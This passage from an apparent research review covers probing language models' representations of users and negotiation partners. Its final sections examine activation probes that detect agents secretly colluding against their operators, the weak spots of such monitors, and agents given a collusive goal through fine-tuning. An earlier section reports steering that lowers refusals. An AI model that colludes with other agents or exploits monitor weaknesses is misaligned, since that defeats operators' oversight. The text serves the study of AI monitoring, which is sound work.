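| Random directions of the same size | 87% |

A push of this size in any direction lowered refusals by about 11 points, and pushing along the intent direction lowered them by another 25. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the model's refusals depend on how it represents the person asking as well as on the request.

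But as well as intent, the direction may partly encode "this request is harmful", or even "refuse", and pushing against either of those would also lower refusals. The direction is the difference between the model's average representations of users it judged benign and users it judged adversarial, and the adversarial group probably made most of the harmful requests. The gender and random vectors don't rule out this explanation. Testing it would take conversations that separate the user's intent from the harmfulness of the request, such as a harmless request from someone who has shown bad intentions, or a risky request from someone with an obviously good reason.

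The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational rather than hostile manner were also almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. A probe along this shared direction would be poor at distinguishing a rude user with an honest question from a user with a harmful aim. "Benign" and "adversarial" are also too broad for a negotiation, where an agent needs to know something more specific, such as that the other side wants firewood.

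### Working out goals from actions

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether models can name specific goals when asked, using planning problems with known answers. In one problem, a simulated person wants block 5 on block 1 and block 3 on block 4, and wants to end up holding block 2. The model is given only the first goal, a description of the problem, and the steps the person expects a robot to take, and must name the other two goals. The person has some false beliefs about the starting position, so the steps may not work in reality.

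The table shows how often two open-weight models found every hidden goal without adding any wrong ones. The "after asking" columns come from a second experiment, in which the models first questioned another language model that had access to the person's goals.

| Type of problem | Gemma-4-26B | Gemma, after asking | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
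| Serving snacks | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Delivering packages | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Planetary rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Neither model asked any questions until the researchers told it to. Asking helped Gemma a lot with stacking blocks but did little for Qwen overall, even though the model answering the questions often simply listed the goals. The answering model also sometimes gave wrong information. Both Gemma and Qwen were more likely to invent goals after asking. On average, 36% of Qwen's answers included goals the person didn't have, up from 11%.

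Some errors in inferring a person's goals from a plan may be unavoidable, because different sets of goals can lead to exactly the same steps. A plan leaves many things true at the end, and the person wanted only some of them. For example, if the plan puts block 3 on block 4 before picking up block 2, the person may want block 3 there or may just have needed it out of the way.

Li, Xiao and colleagues faced the same ambiguity from outside a system. They studied assistants that store information about their users, and asked how much of it an observer could infer from the assistant's choices alone, which would be a privacy risk. If an assistant recommends vegetarian restaurants, it may have stored that its user is vegetarian, or it may recommend those restaurants to everyone in the area. Asking for a restaurant again doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same answer, but asking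 for a caterer might. Suppose an assistant would choose a vegetarian menu 90% of the time if it had stored that its user is vegetarian, and 30% of the time if it hadn't. Seeing it choose a vegetarian menu would then raise the odds that it had stored this from even to three to one.

Their method tests explanations this way, on tasks where the explanations predict different choices. It recovered the stored facts with an F1 score of 0.619 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.100 for the best of seven other methods. Requests chosen to distinguish between the explanations did more than twice as well as the same number of requests in a fixed order.

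A method can predict a choice without identifying the reason for it. In a test on Amazon's memory service for agents, a rival method predicted the assistant's choices almost as well as the proposed method, but scored only 40% as high at recovering the stored facts behind those choices. Some hide-and-seek players also made the right move despite a poor forecast. A probe that accurately predicts a partner's next move may therefore not be detecting the partner's goal. To test for a goal, researchers need situations where two goals would lead to different moves.

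### Keeping self and other apart

An agent's activations also encode its own goals and reactions, and a probe for the partner's goals could pick those up instead. Suppose two agents negotiate over food and firewood, and in every training example one wants food and the other wants firewood. A probe could learn to read the agent's own goal and output the opposite. It would be accurate on these examples but fail when both agents wanted the same thing. Training examples therefore need all four combinations of goals, just as the stories about Noor needed both true and false beliefs.

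The clearest evidence on whether models separate self from other comes from research on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed Anthropic model. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. Because the two emotions varied independently, they could find separate directions for each party's emotion during each party's turn.

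The direction for the human's anger during the human's turn was very similar to the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. The directions for the emotions of whoever was not speaking were also similar to each other. But the speaker's directions were nearly orthogonal to the non-speaker's, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced nearly the same directions. The model therefore seems to track the current speaker and the other party, rather than keeping separate, fixed representations for the user and itself.

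A probe for the current speaker's anger picks up the user's anger while the model reads the user's message and the assistant's anger while it writes a reply, which makes it easy to misread a transcript. To see what the model represents about the user's anger while it is replying, a researcher needs the direction for the other speaker's anger. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, that direction also seems to partly reflect how the current speaker might react, so it may not represent only the other speaker's anger.

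Even during the user's message, Sofroniew and colleagues interpret some of the activity as the model's assessment of the situation rather than the user's feelings. In one prompt, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol for pain and asks for more. When the dose changed from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers on the user's words, although the user was still cheerful. A second Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), reports that training a model to be an assistant makes the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or safety concerns, appear while it is still reading the user's message.

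Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotion that a probe could read at any token. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A character's emotion did become readable again when the text next mentioned that character, which fits the earlier evidence that models look up a character's belief when they need it.

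Two other studies looked for a special representation of the self. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models represent traits the user or the assistant states about themselves in mostly the same way as traits of a third person, even in models as large as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found that, across 25 models, activations just before a reply pointed further along a direction associated with pain when the harm described was aimed at the model than when it was aimed at someone else. But the gap remained when the researchers swapped the user's and the assistant's roles, or gave the model one of nine characters to play. According to the paper, these measurements can't separate the model's own pain from the pain of whoever speaks next.

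All three studies are consistent with models organizing this information by position in the conversation rather than by identity. None of them tested goals, which models might handle differently because a goal lasts longer than a mood. If goals work the same way, "the other speaker" would be enough to identify the partner when two agents talk, but in a group of ten it could mean any of the other nine.

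## Models in live conversation: what one holds about the other

Bob, Carla and Noor exist only in a text, so the text determines what they know. A model in a live conversation has its own context, which may include secret instructions. It also replies, so what one agent writes changes what the other does next. The two agents may also share weights, in which case they are the same network reading two different texts.

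When both sides of a conversation are language models, researchers can examine the activations of each. If one agent is selling a used loveseat and another is bargaining for it, researchers can look up the minimum price in the seller's secret instructions, probe the seller's activations for the price it is using, and probe the buyer's activations for the price the buyer expects. All three may differ.

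### The limit on what an agent can hold about its partner

Let S be the seller's secret minimum price, C the buyer's context and h the buyer's activations. Because the weights are fixed, C determines h. The *mutual information* I(S; C) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about S, on average, where one bit is the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. The *data-processing inequality* says that

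I(S; h) ≤ I(S; C)

Anyone who has the context and the weights can compute the activations, so they can guess the price from the context at least as well as from the activations.

Suppose a seller's minimum price for a loveseat is equally likely to be $20, $25, $35 or $40, which is two bits of uncertainty. Every seller lists it at $50, so the buyer learns nothing about the minimum from the listing. The buyer offers $15. Sellers with a minimum of $20 or $25 reply "$30", and the others reply "$45". The buyer reads "$30" and offers $22, which the seller refuses.

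| Stage | Minimums still possible | Information gained | Best possible accuracy of a probe on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | $20, $25, $35, $40 | 0 bits | 25% |
| Seller replies "$30" | $20, $25 | 1 bit | 50% |
| Seller refuses $22 | $25 | 2 bits | 100% |

After the seller replies "$30", the buyer's activations can't show whether the seller's minimum is $20 or $25, because sellers with either minimum have sent identical messages. A larger model or a better probe would not help. The buyer got more information only by making another offer. Agents don't always seek information unprompted. The models that Sikes and Sreedharan tested asked no questions about a person's goals until told to.

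Running the buyer and seller on the same model does not remove the limit either. The buyer's network may be good at predicting what a seller with each minimum would say, but a seller who says "$30" could still have a minimum of $20 or $25. An exception would be weights trained on this seller's earlier deals, but that training data would then have to count as part of what the buyer has read.

The limit is also a useful check on experiments. If a probe can decode the seller's minimum price from the buyer's activations before the seller has revealed anything, the most likely explanation is a leak, such as the seller's instructions appearing in both models' contexts.

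A message can mislead the model that receives it. If every seller says "I can't go below $40", whatever their real minimum, the sentence carries no information about that minimum. The buyer may believe it anyway, and a probe of the buyer's activations would then read $40, which is what the buyer believes but not the seller's actual minimum. A partner model is A's estimate of B, so probing it doesn't directly reveal B's own state.

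Models seem inclined to believe what people say they will do. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had eight open-weight models predict whether human users would cooperate with an agent in a six-round game. Adding the users' conversation raised accuracy on rounds where users kept their word and lowered it on rounds where they broke it. Users also cooperated more with an agreeable agent than with an extraverted one, but the models' predictions barely differed between the two.

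### When the context holds more than the public messages

The buyer's context includes its own secrets, so a message may tell the buyer more than it tells an outsider. If the seller writes "You can have it for what your sister paid for hers", only someone who knows what the sister paid learns a price. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) works this out for agents that pass messages along a chain. The leak from agent i's output Oᵢ about its secret Sᵢ, to someone who knows the earlier agents' secrets, is

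I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) + I(Sᵢ; earlier secrets | Oᵢ)

The first term is what can be learned from the output alone, and the second is what can be learned only by combining it with the earlier secrets. A probe on the buyer's activations can therefore be more accurate than any reading of the public transcript.

Agents could also exchange activations instead of text. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent sends another its last-layer activations after a learned adapter has processed them. Those activations depend on the sender's whole prompt, including any secret instructions. According to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), a model's activations at the last token almost surely preserve the entire input. A buyer who received the seller's activations might therefore receive the minimum price even if the seller never wrote it. The inequality would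 still hold, but the buyer's input would contain much more information.

### Why read activations at all

If activations preserve the whole input, they contain exactly as much information about the seller as the context does, so reading them would seem pointless. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about BERT, an early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They proved that BERT's activations can't provide more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence itself, and suggested that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all" unless researchers define how easy the information is to extract.

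Probing is useful because it tests how easily information can be extracted. A 300-digit product of two primes determines both of them, but no linear probe could read them off. Processing can make information easier to use without adding any, so *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure of information for which the data-processing inequality does not hold. *Conditional probing* (2021) suggests measuring the gain by comparing what a probe can extract from a simple baseline with what it can extract from the baseline and the activations together. For a partner model, the baseline would be the conversation so far, given as a list of offers and a summary of the text.

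In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) come close to running this test. They predicted the next moves of 91 agents that students had built for a bargaining contest. The baseline used the state of the game, past offers, a summary of the dialogue and up to 16 of the same agent's earlier games. They then added activations from a small language model that had read only the public part of the game, with all private values masked.

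Activations from Gemma-2-2B raised the AUROC for predicting whether an agent would accept an offer in the bargaining games from 0.791 to 0.831. In a second type of game, where a buyer and a seller negotiate a price, the best small model added 4.9 points. The activations were more useful than the small model's own answer to the same question, and the combined method beat directly asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, for a prediction. When predicting the size of an agent's next offer, the activations cut the typical error from $552 to $473 on a $10,000 split in the bargaining games. They added little in the price negotiations, where past offers already predicted the next one well.

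A language model's activations can make public evidence about an agent easier to use. But the researchers predicted the agent's actions, not its private value, and the small model was an outside reader instead of the agent's partner.

### An ideal estimate of two agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the exchanges between two simulated agents. Each agent was a simple random machine with a few hidden states. It took the other's last action as input, changed state and acted in turn. The best possible estimate of each agent can be computed exactly, because Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hidden state from the visible actions.

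Linear probes on the trained network's last layer recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. (R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that does no better than always giving the average.) When the researchers replaced the estimate for one agent with an estimate from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied, though the method did not work for every type of machine they tried.

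The network kept a separate estimate for each agent, which takes far fewer numbers than a single estimate covering every combination of their states. In one experiment, agents passed messages round a circle, and an ideal observer needed eight numbers to describe its estimate of each agent. For five agents, separate estimates take 40 numbers and a single combined estimate takes 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048. The trained networks used about as many dimensions as separate estimates need.

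Separate estimates of each agent are enough only when the observer sees every action. Suppose a mediator reads the seller's messages but not the buyer's. If the seller drops to $30, the seller may have a low minimum or the buyer may be tough, so what the mediator concludes about one depends on what it concludes about the other. In one group of simulations, hiding one agent's actions raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needed from 8 to about 22. The number needed to cover 95% of the variation in the transformers' activations also rose, from 16 to 27 on average.

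These conditions are tightly controlled, since the machines have only a handful of states and the transformers trained only on their exchanges. But tests show both that the network's estimates are accurate and that the network uses them. Studies of conversations between real language models haven't yet shown both.

### Synchrony between two language models

When people talk or cooperate, their brain activity tends to become correlated, which neuroscientists call *inter-brain synchrony*. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony between Socially Interacting Language Models*, looked for an equivalent in pairs of language models.

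The models played characters in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment for social encounters, such as two friends choosing what music to play or one person trying to sell another a television. Each agent has a personality, a background and a goal that the other can't see. One scenario is the sale of an Italian leather loveseat listed at $50, where the buyer has a secret target of $46 and the seller has one of $26.50. Each pair of models played 450 combinations of scenario and characters, with three random seeds for each, in conversations of up to eight turns.

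The researchers used six open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Mistral family and three from the Llama family. Pairing each with every other and with a copy of itself gives 21 pairs. They measured synchrony as follows:

1. At each turn, they recorded the speaker's activations in every layer at the last token of its prompt, just before it started writing.
2. For each combination of a layer in A and a layer in B, they fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) that predicts B's activation from the activation A had just before B's turn.
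3. They calculated R² on conversations that they had left out of the fitting.
4. For each layer of A, they kept the R² of the best-predicted layer of B and counted negative values as zero. They averaged these over A's layers, did the same from B to A's next turn, and averaged the two directions.

The synchrony score, SyncR², was 0.75 for two copies of Llama-3-8B, 0.55 for Llama-3-8B with Mistral-7B-v0.2, and 0.46 for two copies of Mistral-7B-v0.2. The mixed pair scored higher than the two Mistral copies, so sharing weights was not enough for high synchrony. Scores also rose with the closeness of the characters' relationship, from strangers to romantic partners.

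Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they replaced A with a passive reader, which received the same background and conversation but no instruction to take part. SyncR² fell significantly in all three groups of pairs (Mistral, Llama and mixed). In the second, they paired A's activations with B's from one or more turns later than in the main test, and the score fell sharply.

### What the controls rule out

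The time lag rules out explanations that hold at every turn, such as the characters' backgrounds or how far the conversation has gone. The passive reader shows that reading the same transcript does not account for the full score.

Neither control rules out a third explanation, that A's activations predict A's own next message. Just before A writes "I'd like $500 for it", its activations already encode much of that message. When B reads the message, B's activations reflect it too. A's activations can therefore predict B's even if A represents nothing about B. This would also explain both control results. A passive reader isn't instructed to write, so its activations probably encode less of the next message, and with a time lag, other messages come in between.

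The collapse with a time lag is also suspiciously complete. Two agents haggling over a loveseat at turn 3 are usually still haggling over it at turn 4, so at least the topic should remain predictable. The regression may be too weak to detect it. Most of the models compute 4,096 numbers per token, and each regression was trained on only about 5,200 examples. By the textbook formula for ordinary linear regression, this ratio multiplies the unexplained variation in new data by about 4.7, so a relationship that explains 75% of the variation would get a negative R² and count as zero. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the regression penalizes large weights and larger samples improved the results little. Still, a score near zero does not show that two sets of activations are unrelated.

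### Does synchrony go with better conversations?

Zhang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model, grade the conversations on seven scales, including whether each agent achieved its goal, kept its secrets and behaved believably. Pairs with higher synchrony got higher grades. The researchers then controlled for each model's ability to follow instructions and, separately, its ability to reason over long texts.

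| Pairs | Number of pairs | Correlation with grades | Controlling for instruction-following | Controlling for long-text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral with Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mistral with Llama | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama with Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

They conclude that the correlation remains positive and significant after these controls. But with six pairs and one control variable, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither 0.81 nor 0.27 is significant. For the Llama pairs, instruction-following accounts for most of the relationship. The six pairs in each family also come from only three models, so they are not independent observations.

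Newer models scored higher on both synchrony and performance. They may write more predictably, which would raise synchrony, and also play their characters better, which would raise performance. That could explain the correlation without any modelling of the partner.

### Being able to predict a partner's activations is different from modelling the partner

*Mutual predictability* means that one agent's activations help predict the other's. A partner model is narrower because it must be about the partner specifically.

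SyncR² can be high even when one model has no information about what its partner wants. Suppose the seller's activations vary equally in 1,000 directions, one of which encodes its minimum price. If the buyer's activations perfectly predict every direction except that one, R² is 0.999. If they perfectly predict only that one, R² is 0.001, even though the minimum price is the most useful information for the buyer.

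Zhang and colleagues suggest that synchrony may arise because each agent models the other's state of mind. In an extra experiment that tests this more directly, they told each agent to start its turn by naming one of eight emotions and one of five types of action, and hid these labels from the partner. Only two of the models followed the format reliably. Probes on the partner's activations predicted the speaker's previous and next emotions better than a baseline that always gave the average distribution of emotions, but predicted the speaker's next type of action only slightly better than the baseline.

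But an angry message usually sounds angry, so the probe could work from the text. Showing that the partner had worked out the emotion would require a baseline that also includes the text. The speaker's next emotion also depends partly on what the partner is about to write, which the partner's activations encode. Zhang and colleagues didn't alter any activations to see whether behaviour changed, which they say a causal test would require.

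*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) studied language models that described abstract tangram shapes to each other, and compared real pairs with "pseudo" pairs of agents that had not played together. The agents' wording was similar, but mostly because the shapes suggested the same words. The synchrony data could support a similar control, which would pair A's activations from one conversation with B's at the same turn of another conversation that has the same scenario and characters but a different random seed. If the synchrony score stayed high, it would reflect the scenario and not the particular conversation.

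Even if synchrony dropped in this test, that would only show that it depends on the text the agents exchange. To find a partner model, researchers would need to give the seller different minimum prices and check whether the buyer's activations predict the minimum better than a simple baseline built from the buyer's context. They would then need to steer the buyer's estimate to see whether its offers change.

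### Mice and artificial agents

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about brain synchrony between people. Scientific American's *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact* gives the simplest explanation, that two brains match because they are seeing or hearing the same thing, but reports that recent research suggests this is not always the whole explanation. Weizhe Hong, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, led a 2025 *Nature* study of this question with Jonathan Kao.

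Researchers recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of interacting mice, according to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*. They separated each animal's brain activity into a shared part, synchronized with the other animal's, and a unique part, which was not. Inhibitory neurons, which regulate the activity of other neurons, had a larger shared part than excitatory ones. The researchers then trained artificial agents to interact socially and found the same division in their networks.

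When the researchers disrupted the shared part in the artificial agents, social behaviour fell substantially. The release calls this direct evidence that synchronized activity drives social interaction, and it is stronger evidence than the correlations between language models because it comes from an intervention. But an agent's shared activity probably includes most of its information about its partner, and an agent without that information will interact less whether or not synchrony itself matters. Disrupting the unique part by the same amount would help show whether the effect is specific to the shared part.

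The team also reports that shared activity arises because each animal represents the other's individual actions, not simply because the animals behave in a coordinated way. This is closer to a partner model than anything in the language-model study, but the animals can see each other's actions, whereas a buyer can't see a seller's minimum price. In the loveseat negotiation, the seller's minimum would be in the seller's unique part if the buyer had not worked it out. If the seller lies that it can't go below $40 and the buyer believes it, both agents encode the claim, so the lie would be in the shared part.

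## Combining readings from every agent in a group

Collusion detection is the nearest working example of reading each agent separately to draw a conclusion about the whole group. Agents collude when they secretly work together towards an outcome the operator has not approved. To detect this, researchers run a probe on each agent's activations, then combine the scores into one number for the group, called a *group statistic*.

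These probes test whether an agent is colluding, not what it believes about its partners, so their success would not show that partner models can explain a group. But anyone combining partner models would face two of the same problems. They would need a rule for turning many uncertain readings into one conclusion. They would also need to know that the probe detects more than a sentence in the agent's prompt, which has turned out to be the harder problem.

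### One score for each agent

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses two options and votes. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. Half of the runs are honest. In the other half, two agents have secret instructions to get the weaker option chosen, and they exchange private messages before the public discussion. All four agents run on the same open-weight model.

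The instructed agents didn't always collude. The researchers discarded 14 of the 50 collusion runs because the two agents had not both voted for their target or their messages showed no coordination. On the remaining 36 they trained a linear probe to tell colluders from honest agents. Its learned weights give a direction d, and each agent's score is

s = z · d

where z is the agent's activation at the end of its public message, taken from the middle layers. The researchers then compared five group statistics:

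- *Peak Suspicion* is the highest score in the group.
- *Deception Split* is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- *Asymmetry Probe* is a small classifier that receives the variance, range and mean of the scores, plus the Deception Split.
- *Sorted Concatenation* is a classifier that receives all four agents' activations, ordered by score.
- *Activation Alignment* is the average similarity between the agents' activations, and ignores the scores.

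### Why the statistics disagree

The example below uses invented scores for three groups of five agents. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for honest agents and 2 for colluders.

| Group | Scores | Highest score | Mean score | Likelihood ratio of the best subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 0.2, 0.0, −0.3, −0.4 | **3.0** | 0.5 | 11 |
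| B | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.3 | **1.1** | 3.3 |
| C | 2.4, 2.2, 0.1, −0.3, −0.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | **181** |

The highest score picks out group A as the most suspicious, the mean picks out B, and the likelihood ratio picks out C.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the scores are if a particular subgroup is colluding than if everyone is honest. For one agent with score s, it is e^(2s − 2) under these assumptions. A score of 2.4 is about 16 times as likely from a colluder as from an honest agent, and a score of 2.2 is about 11 times as likely. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives 181 for the pair. It isn't known in advance who is colluding, so the monitor tries all 26 subgroups of two or more agents and keeps the largest ratio. Group A's largest ratio is low because collusion takes at least two agents, and its second-highest scorer looks honest.

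The likelihood ratio also depends on choices that the monitor can't check. Averaging over all 26 subgroups instead of keeping the best one still ranks C first, but moves B above A. Assuming that colluders typically score half a point above honest agents, instead of two, makes the best-subgroup ratio rank B first.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio is the best test for any given rate of false alarms when both possibilities are fully specified. There is no such guarantee when the subgroup and the strength of its signal are unknown. As far as Rose and colleagues know, nobody has shown that any one test is best in every such case, and they suspect that none is. The same problem arises when combining readings over time. A monitor should use each agent's highest reading so far if colluders give themselves away rarely but clearly, and the average if they give off a weak signal in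 every round.

Some statistics also miss certain groups. Deception Split compares the agents' readings with each other, so it barely rises when all the readings are slightly high, as in group B.

The mathematics behind Peak Suspicion and Deception Split assumes that the agents' scores are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model reading the same discussion. Suppose a threshold on the mean of five scores would flag 5% of honest groups if the scores were independent. If honest agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the same threshold flags 17% of honest groups.

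The highest score in a group becomes less informative as the group grows. If each honest agent has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, an honest group of four triggers a false alarm about 4% of the time, and a group of 100 about 63% of the time. When Rose and colleagues increased the group from four agents to eight but kept two colluders, the AUROC of Peak Suspicion on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. The AUROC of Sorted Concatenation fell from 0.82 to 0.64.

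### New tasks, and coordination that nobody instructed

At least four of the five statistics scored 1.00 for every model on committee scenarios from subject areas left out of the training data. To see whether the probes had learned something more general, the researchers applied them without retraining to six other kinds of task, such as code review, stock recommendations and news writing. They also tested them on blackjack games in which two of the four players secretly share information about the cards through their table talk. The table shows the AUROC of the best and worst group statistic for each model.

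| Model | Six new kinds of task, best | Six new kinds of task, worst | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 (Asymmetry) | 0.73 (Alignment) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 (Split) | 0.48 (Alignment) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.86 (Asymmetry) | 0.58 (Alignment) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.72 (Alignment) | 0.56 (Peak) | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Activation Alignment was the worst statistic on the new tasks for three of the models and the best for the fourth. The "best" columns therefore somewhat overstate the performance an operator could expect, because the operator would have to pick a statistic before seeing the results. The gpt-oss-20B row covers only three of the six kinds of task, because all the model's collusion attempts in the other three ended in refusals or failed the researchers' check.

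AUROC also doesn't show how well a monitor would perform when false alarms have to be rare. On the six new kinds of task with Llama-3.1-70B, the best statistic caught 38% of collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is uncertain because 36 honest runs are too few to measure a 1% rate.

Transfer was weaker when nobody had told the agents to collude. In an environment designed by Xinrui Shi and colleagues, two agents accept or reject each other's work, but a bug stops them from sending enough information to check it. In 229 of the 480 rounds that Rose and colleagues ran, at least one agent approved work improperly. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64. The three statistics that use only the probe scores performed at chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers can't tell whether the agents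 deliberately colluded or just judged badly.

A second experiment, modelled on an incident in which agents shared solutions on a message board, gave AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74. These results show very little, because only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution. The researchers also applied one model's probes to another model with shorter activations, and had to cut the probe vectors down to fit.

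### Agents who get the instruction and refuse

In the committee experiments, only the colluders had secret instructions. Rose and colleagues tried to stop the probe from relying on this difference by varying the wording of the instructions and, in the final round, giving all four agents an identical user message. But the colluders' instructions were still in their system prompts, at the start of the context. An agent's activations depend on all the preceding text, so the probe could still have detected the instructions.

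They also trained a probe to tell apart two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. Like the shuffled-label tests of probes on stories, this control makes overfitting a less likely explanation for the main probe's results. The control can't show whether the main probe detects the instruction, because neither half was given one.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added the missing cases. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, played by Qwen3-14B, and built a second task about code review. The *decliners* received the collusion instruction plus a note that they had decided not to go along with it, and then refused in the private channel. The *free choosers* received the instruction with the words "whether you go along with this is entirely your own decision", and 1,802 of them joined in while 560 refused.

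A probe trained to separate two groups can use anything that differs between them. The table adapts the list that Mohsin and Rahman give.

| Groups compared | What differs between them | What a high AUROC could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and decliners | Decline note, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and decliners, with the instruction and private messages deleted | Only what each agent wrote in public | Traces of the goal or decision in the agent's own words |
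| Agents with the same collusion instruction, some of whom acted on it | Decision | Decision |
| Free choosers who joined and who refused | Decision | Decision |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights, and agents trained on honest replies | Weights, goal, decision | Goal, decision, or some other trace of the training text |
| Any groups read after the vote | Result of the vote | Result of the vote |

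The last row shows that when the researchers counted only successful collusion and looked after the vote, a rule that checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without a probe. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing. According to Mohsin and Rahman, the original committee results have the flaw of being measured after the vote. Rose's team is inconsistent about when it took the activations. One appendix says that they were averaged over the three rounds of discussion, and another says that they came from the final recommendation.

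The probe built to the published recipe scored colluders above decliners only 46% of the time, no better than chance. A second published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal ones, did no better when Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented it, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners. Even a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, message count and committee size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC was only 0.54 for colluders against decliners.

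The researchers then trained two better probes. They trained one to separate colluders from honest agents, decliners and several other lookalikes, such as agents who coordinate in private for a good reason. They trained the other only on free choosers, so it could not rely on whether the instruction was present.

| AUROC for separating… | Probe trained with decliners | Probe trained on free choices |
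|---|---|---|
| Colluders from decliners | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders from decliners, with the instruction and private messages deleted | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers who joined from those who refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a trained-in goal from agents trained on honest replies | 0.995 | 0.93 |

For the second row, the researchers ran the model again on the same public messages, with the instruction and private exchange removed. The first probe's near-perfect score almost disappeared, so it had mostly been relying on the instruction and the note that cancelled it. Deleting text also gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could account for some of the drop. But the probe trained on free choices kept more of its signal after the same deletion, so deleting the text doesn't remove all the signal. In repeats with the code review task and two larger models, the first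 probe's score fell somewhat less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

Two other results support this. When colluders had the instruction but never made a deal or voted for the target, the first probe still flagged 59% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 90% when they acted. Among agents free to choose whether to join, those that refused scored on average 2.2 standard deviations above a normal message, and those that joined scored 4.9. Part of the score follows the decision, and much of the rest seems to come from the prompt.

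*Why2Speak* (2026) found a similar separation in a single model that reads a situation and decides whether to intervene. Before the model began to reason in writing, a probe could identify about half the time which of five kinds of situation it was facing, compared with 20% for guessing. The decision could be read only late in the reasoning. A high score early on may therefore reflect what the model has just read about rather than a decision it has made.

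### What the group statistic could and couldn't fix

With the better-trained probe, the choice of statistic made little difference. Before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the highest score caught 86% of collusion attempts, a likelihood ratio over unknown subgroups caught 85%, and a statistic based on the widest gap between any subgroup and the rest caught 76%. A probe trained with the published recipe caught 6% using the same activations and the highest score, so changing which agents counted as honest in training mattered far more than changing how the scores were combined.

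The gap statistic also identified exactly which agents were in the colluding group, without being given the group's size. However, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, the scores it combined mostly showed which agents had received the instruction. A monitor that could read the prompts wouldn't need a probe to learn that, but the probe would help if an instruction had entered an agent's context through a route the operator can't see.

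The probe trained on free choices comes closer to reading the decision, but it is a weak monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19% of attempts, and 45% after the researchers added more kinds of honest agent to its training. Its worst false alarms came from agents who coordinated in private for an honest reason, so it may partly detect private agreement in general.

### A goal with no instruction

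Mohsin and Rahman also tested agents whose goal appears nowhere in the prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders who had acted on their collusion instruction, with that instruction deleted, and another copy on replies from honest coordinators. Every agent received the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents running on the first copy voted for the target in 96% of cases, and agents on the second copy never did.

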